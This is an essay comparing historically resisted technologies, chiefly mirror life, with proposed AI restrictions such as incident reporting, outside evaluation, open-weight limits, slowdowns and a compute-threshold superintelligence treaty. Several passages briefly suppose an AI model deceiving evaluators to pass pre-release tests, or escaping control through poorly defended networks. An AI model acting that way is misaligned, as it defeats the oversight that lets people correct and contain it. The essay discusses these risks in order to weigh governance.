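People sometimes leave a promising technology alone even when no law stops them. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which somebody could expect substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it, because of harms that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has written case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, according to the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

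Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Nobody has tried it on a large scale, partly because many scientists oppose it. The estimate assumes that the cooling would work without terrible side effects, but nobody knows whether it would. No company could easily charge people for a cooler planet, so any one decision-maker had much less incentive to try it than the total suggests.

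In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. Nobody tested the first COVID-19 vaccines this way, although thousands of people volunteered. Having the vaccines even a few weeks earlier could have saved many lives, but the ordinary trials were unusually quick, so it is hard to say how much time a challenge trial would have gained.

These cases weaken the claim that someone will always build whatever is feasible, which was one of Bostrom's reasons in 2003 for building superintelligence soon. They don't refute it, because people could still take up either technology later.

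### Mirror life

The fear of mirror life is the closest current parallel to the fear of losing control of AI. Scientists who had hoped to create mirror life now advise against it because it might spread beyond anyone's control.

Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium, which scientists might be able to make in a laboratory, would have all of these molecules the other way round. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution couldn't produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

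Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by the shape of their molecules, and most antibiotics work only on molecules of the usual handedness. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and crops with little to stop it, and spread through the wild like an invasive species. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but perhaps still enough to grow. The WHO thinks that doctors could eventually develop drugs and vaccines for people, but that protecting every other vulnerable species would probably be impossible.

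In December 2024, 38 scientists described these dangers in *Science* and in an accompanying 299-page technical report. Two of the scientists were Nobel laureates, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They advised that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. Germany's expert committee on biological safety reviewed their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings.

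The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that much of the case against mirror life is extrapolation. Nobody can fully test that case without making the organism. Physicists had the same difficulty when they asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they could calculate an answer using more reliable equations than ecologists have. The decision not to make mirror bacteria is still fairly easy because people would give up so little. The bacteria's main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for drugs, and chemists can already make those without them.

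By late 2026 official bodies had started to act. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief recommended a global forum to agree on red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) went further and prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

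Restrictions on mirror life still have large gaps. No binding global ban exists, and a footnote in the American policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. The policy also lets researchers design organisms on a computer, unless they work with certain foreign countries or institutions. Yet it covers much more than mirror life. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said in a public statement that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A ban that would block little useful research on its own can block much more when a government bundles it with others.

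It is unclear whether anyone is trying to make a mirror bacterium. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to in October 2025, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation RAND, write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a working mirror cell. Both could be right, since a laboratory can announce a goal before starting work on it. Most estimates are that the first mirror organism is at least ten years away. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that $500 million to $1 billion might speed this up, a sum that many governments and some individuals could afford.

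Scientists also disagree about how early to stop the research. Some would prohibit making mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the structures that build proteins in every cell, because a mirror organism would need them. But the same research could lead to useful drugs. The Straits Times article suggests gradually increasing scrutiny as work gets closer to something that can reproduce. This would spare most useful research, but someone would have to know how close each laboratory was.

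Kalra and colleagues argue that the usual approach of watching a technology and fixing problems as they appear can't work for mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs before then. Since the materials are available worldwide, they want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. Nuclear powers rarely made such promises, but a government that believed the warning would have no reason to want a mirror bacterium.

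Mirror life differs from AI in two important ways. Hardly anyone expects to get rich from it, so scientists who give it up lose little. And although a mirror bacterium could spread, it couldn't anticipate attempts to stop it and plan around them.

### Why some restrictions held

Five conditions explain most of these results. The table judges how far each case met them, and some of the entries are debatable.

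| Restriction | Few suppliers | Physical bottleneck | Compliance easy to check | Cheap substitute | Harm that all sides feared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | Held, then relaxed |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly held, at high cost |
| CFCs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Encryption exports | No | No | No | No | No | Failed |
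| Gene-edited children | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | One well-documented breach |
| German nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Held, at high cost |
| Mirror life | Yes, so far | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Untested |

A government can enforce almost any restriction, wise or foolish, when a technology has few suppliers, a bottleneck and easy checks. Whether the restriction is worth having depends much more on what people will use instead. Germany fully enforced its nuclear closures, since nobody could hide a power station from inspectors, but air pollution from the replacement power killed people. A shared fear reduces the need for enforcement, because few governments want to cheat on a rule that protects them too.

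Seven cases can't establish a general law, and well-known cases may not be typical, because hardly anyone would know if scientists had quietly dropped a dangerous idea fifty years ago. Governments can sometimes create these conditions. For example, CFC substitutes became cheap partly because manufacturers expected limits on CFCs.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Inventing something takes skilled people, money and the prospect of profit, and countries that defy international rules rarely have all three. Copying is easier because the design already exists and is known to work. With the help of stolen designs, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States did. No one has yet created mirror life, so governments only need to prevent its invention.

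## The restrictions proposed for AI

Some proposals for restricting AI would limit who gets abilities that already exist, while others would delay or prevent much more dangerous ones. Governments can no longer prevent the invention of capable language models, because companies have already released them and many people have copies, but they could still try to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. The table lists the main proposals from mildest to strictest.

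| Proposal | Main risk it addresses | What people would give up | Could governments enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Misuse and accidents, with some warning of loss of control | Staff time and a few trade secrets | Mostly, against established companies |
| Outside evaluation before release | Misuse | Weeks or months of access to each new model | Yes for products, less easily inside a laboratory |
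| Licences and limits on open models | Misuse | Cheap models that anyone can study and adapt | Poorly, unless most countries that build AI take part |
| Coordinated slowdown | Loss of control | Earlier medical and economic benefits | Only with access to companies' internal work |
| Conditional prohibition of superintelligence | Loss of control | Whatever only superintelligence could provide | Only with a measurable definition |
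| Enforced global ban | Loss of control | The same, perhaps for decades, and some ordinary research | Perhaps, while dangerous AI needs many chips |

### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Most of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute the claim that this threshold spares them the cost.

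Reporting places little burden on developers and helps with almost every risk, but a developer can comply without revealing much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use.

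A reporting law can also miss the incidents that matter most. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make developers of the largest commercial systems report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut those systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that refused would face fines of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill apparently wouldn't have covered the attack that prompted it.

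### Outside evaluation before release

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trials, and several proposals would treat the most capable AI models in a similar way. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test them for biological and cyber threats and for loss of control, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. A regulator could then block a model that was too dangerous. The White House was planning to vet leading models before their wide release, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

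The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. However, the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

Testing before release is most useful against misuse. It can show whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, and it can give defenders time to prepare. For that reason Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard voluntary testing as a fairly mild measure. Users would have to wait for new models, and an overcautious regulator could make them wait a long time. Testing is less useful against loss of control, because that can begin before release and a deceptive model might pass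 the test.

Embedded evaluators could help with both problems. They are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do, so they can examine how a model is trained as well as how the finished model behaves. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. That month the heads of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court. Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who find a danger also need somebody with the power to stop the work.

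### Licences and limits on open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted. Some developers publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and change the model. People can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Some advocates of restriction would therefore prohibit open-weight versions of the most capable models, or require a licence to build or distribute them.

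People would lose a good deal under such rules. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can examine the model's internals. Open models also give small firms some protection if the few companies that sell the best closed models raise their prices.

A government can enforce a licence against a company with offices and customers in its territory, but it has much less power over a developer abroad and none over copies that people have already downloaded. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to look harder at American companies that host Chinese open-weight models (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). Even if Congress stopped those companies from hosting the models, people could download them elsewhere.

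Congress faced a similar question about information after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the version Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. That was a sensible compromise for instructions, which do no harm until somebody follows them. It would work less well for a model that can carry out an attack itself, since its developer might not have knowingly aided a crime.

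### Nonproliferation or resilience

Licences, limits on open models and export controls on chips are forms of nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most such measures to fail. They would focus instead on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm from any source and recover from it.

They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. The methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so rivals can match the best models within months. They estimate that open models are also only months behind. Figures for the gap between American and Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, are similar. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

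If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long, which gives a defender using the better model a large advantage. But a hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers still has only eight months before attackers can download a model as good at hacking as today's best.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers had the same flaws. If most products relied on a few approved models, one flaw could likewise affect them all. The protection nonproliferation offers could also end suddenly if one model's weights leaked or someone found a cheaper way to train one. Society would then be worse off if it had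 neglected its other defences.

Resilience policies aim to interrupt a harm at any of the steps that lead to it. Someone who gets advice on a biological weapon from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can track dangerous materials and make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. They can also defend against cyberattacks by paying people to report security flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. But they need many agencies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this and has done little so far.

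Defenders of restriction answer that AI does have a physical bottleneck. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced of them. Large data centres also use too much electricity to hide easily. However, some restricted chips still get past the controls. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, has faced allegations that it helped supply them to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

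Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Restricting access to chips is therefore a poor way to contain abilities that open models already have, but a better way to delay a system that nobody has trained yet. The restrictions will cause less delay as training gets cheaper.

Resilience has a different weakness because it relies on people still being in control after the harm. But it can make a permanent loss of control less likely, since well-defended networks would give an escaping AI system fewer places to go.

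The number of developers matters in opposite ways to the two sides. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a system. With three developers, the chance that at least one does so is 3%. With thirty, it is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If people can recover from such an event, thirty developers may still be better than three, because the other twenty-nine can help contain it and no single company dominates. If they can't recover, having only three is much safer, though those companies would hold enormous power.

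### A coordinated slowdown

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to slow the improvement of their models, but not stop it. His essay linked to an open letter in which employees of AI companies had also called for pacing the frontier. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling powerful ones. He now expects an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He wants embedded evaluators, and he also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits and governments to seek an agreement with China. He wants government support as well, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

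In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic added proposals for American legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that one is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, to prevent a new model from immediately developing its successor without human involvement. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later ones more capable.

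Making companies wait before they use a new model in their research slows them more when AI is improving itself faster. During the wait, a company can continue its research with the previous model. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, a company that waits 90 days loses nine days' worth of work at the old speed. If it would have made research three times as fast, the company loses 180 days' worth. The rule would therefore hardly affect a company whose models contributed little to research, but it would seriously slow one that was close to a self-improvement loop.

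The restriction would also be easy to evade. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic exempts safety research from its own rule and decides what counts as safety research. The article makes a similar objection to Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company took the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if necessary.

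OpenAI said in September that it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, it had nevertheless released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks without collapsing, but each company decided for itself when to resume.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its head, Amodei, proposed slowing it down. If everyone slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. Anthropic's interest in the proposal is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

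Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported Amodei but expected only releases to slow down, not research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Slower releases might reduce misuse but would do little to prevent loss of control, because the most capable systems would still be running inside the companies, where fewer people could observe them.

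A slowdown would delay new medicines and might hurt people's savings. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reports that optimism about AI was the main reason for the stock market's gains over the previous year.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Under the prohibition, people could keep using existing AI, and developers could continue to improve medical and other specialised systems.

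The statement leaves open who would judge whether its conditions had been met and how governments would enforce the prohibition until then. Nobody can measure in advance whether a planned system will be superintelligent. UA.News describes a related proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Regulators would find that gap just as hard to measure. An enforceable law would need a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computation a developer uses in training.

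Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to impose a ban now and enforce it worldwide. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, have drafted a treaty for this purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

- nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations;
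- anyone who uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring;
- training below 10²² is free of controls;
- anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new ones would be strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow.

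Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. A group with 16 chips would then need about a week to reach 10²² and about two years to reach 10²⁴:

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

A hidden cluster ten times as large, worth about $5 million, would reach that point in roughly ten weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to find sites much smaller than today's largest data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest combining supply records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers, spies and short-notice inspections.

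Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what takes about 10²⁷ now. The treaty would therefore prohibit some research into algorithms as well. This is its most troubling rule, because governments would have to monitor what computer scientists study, and new ideas are much harder to detect than data centres.

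Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. But they argue that partial measures would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

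Those estimates may be too pessimistic. Companies that trail the leaders can catch up by copying the leaders' methods, but they would then have to make the next discoveries themselves. A pause by the leaders could therefore delay superintelligence by more than the length of their lead.

### The politics in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they are planning many AI bills, whereas the outgoing Republican-led Congress declined to pass legislation restricting AI. Some Republicans may support the new bills. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator Ted Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

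Much of the argument in Congress is about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones. Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum.

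President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He could veto any bill that imposed one, and the Democrats' majorities are well short of the two thirds needed in each house to override him.

The response in China was also hostile. Global Times, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training.

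### Measures for a normal technology and for an uncontrollable one

People who disagree about superintelligence accept many of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, transparency about high-stakes systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also list auditing as a point of agreement. Amodei wants some of the same measures to guard against much larger dangers. These measures would be worthwhile even if AI were no more dangerous than aircraft, because the burden they impose is modest.

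The threat of misuse alone justifies quick outside tests of the few most capable models. Frazier would exempt most AI, which he calls "Boring AI", from such rules, and would have regulators intervene in the most advanced AI only against proven risks. He also wants AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them. His approach suits ordinary products, where regulators can observe the harm and respond, but not a permanent loss of control.

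Open-weight models are the hardest case. If AI is a normal technology, publishing weights promotes competition and gives defenders better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend publishing them for those reasons, but concede that doing so could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but a government can't recall weights that people have already copied. It would be reasonable to leave current open models unrestricted and require more testing before a developer publishes the weights of a much more capable one.

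A mandatory slowdown or ban would be hard to justify by the risk of misuse alone, because resilience measures and testing would sacrifice much less. The case for either depends on a real prospect of losing control of AI. Waiting periods require the least confidence in that prospect, because they sacrifice little unless AI is already speeding up its own development. A global ban requires the most confidence, along with good reason to think that people would use the time to make AI safer.

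Governments that aren't convinced a ban is justified could still make owners register large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as hardware spreads. A register would intrude very little on ordinary users, and governments would know where to send inspectors if they later decided on a ban.
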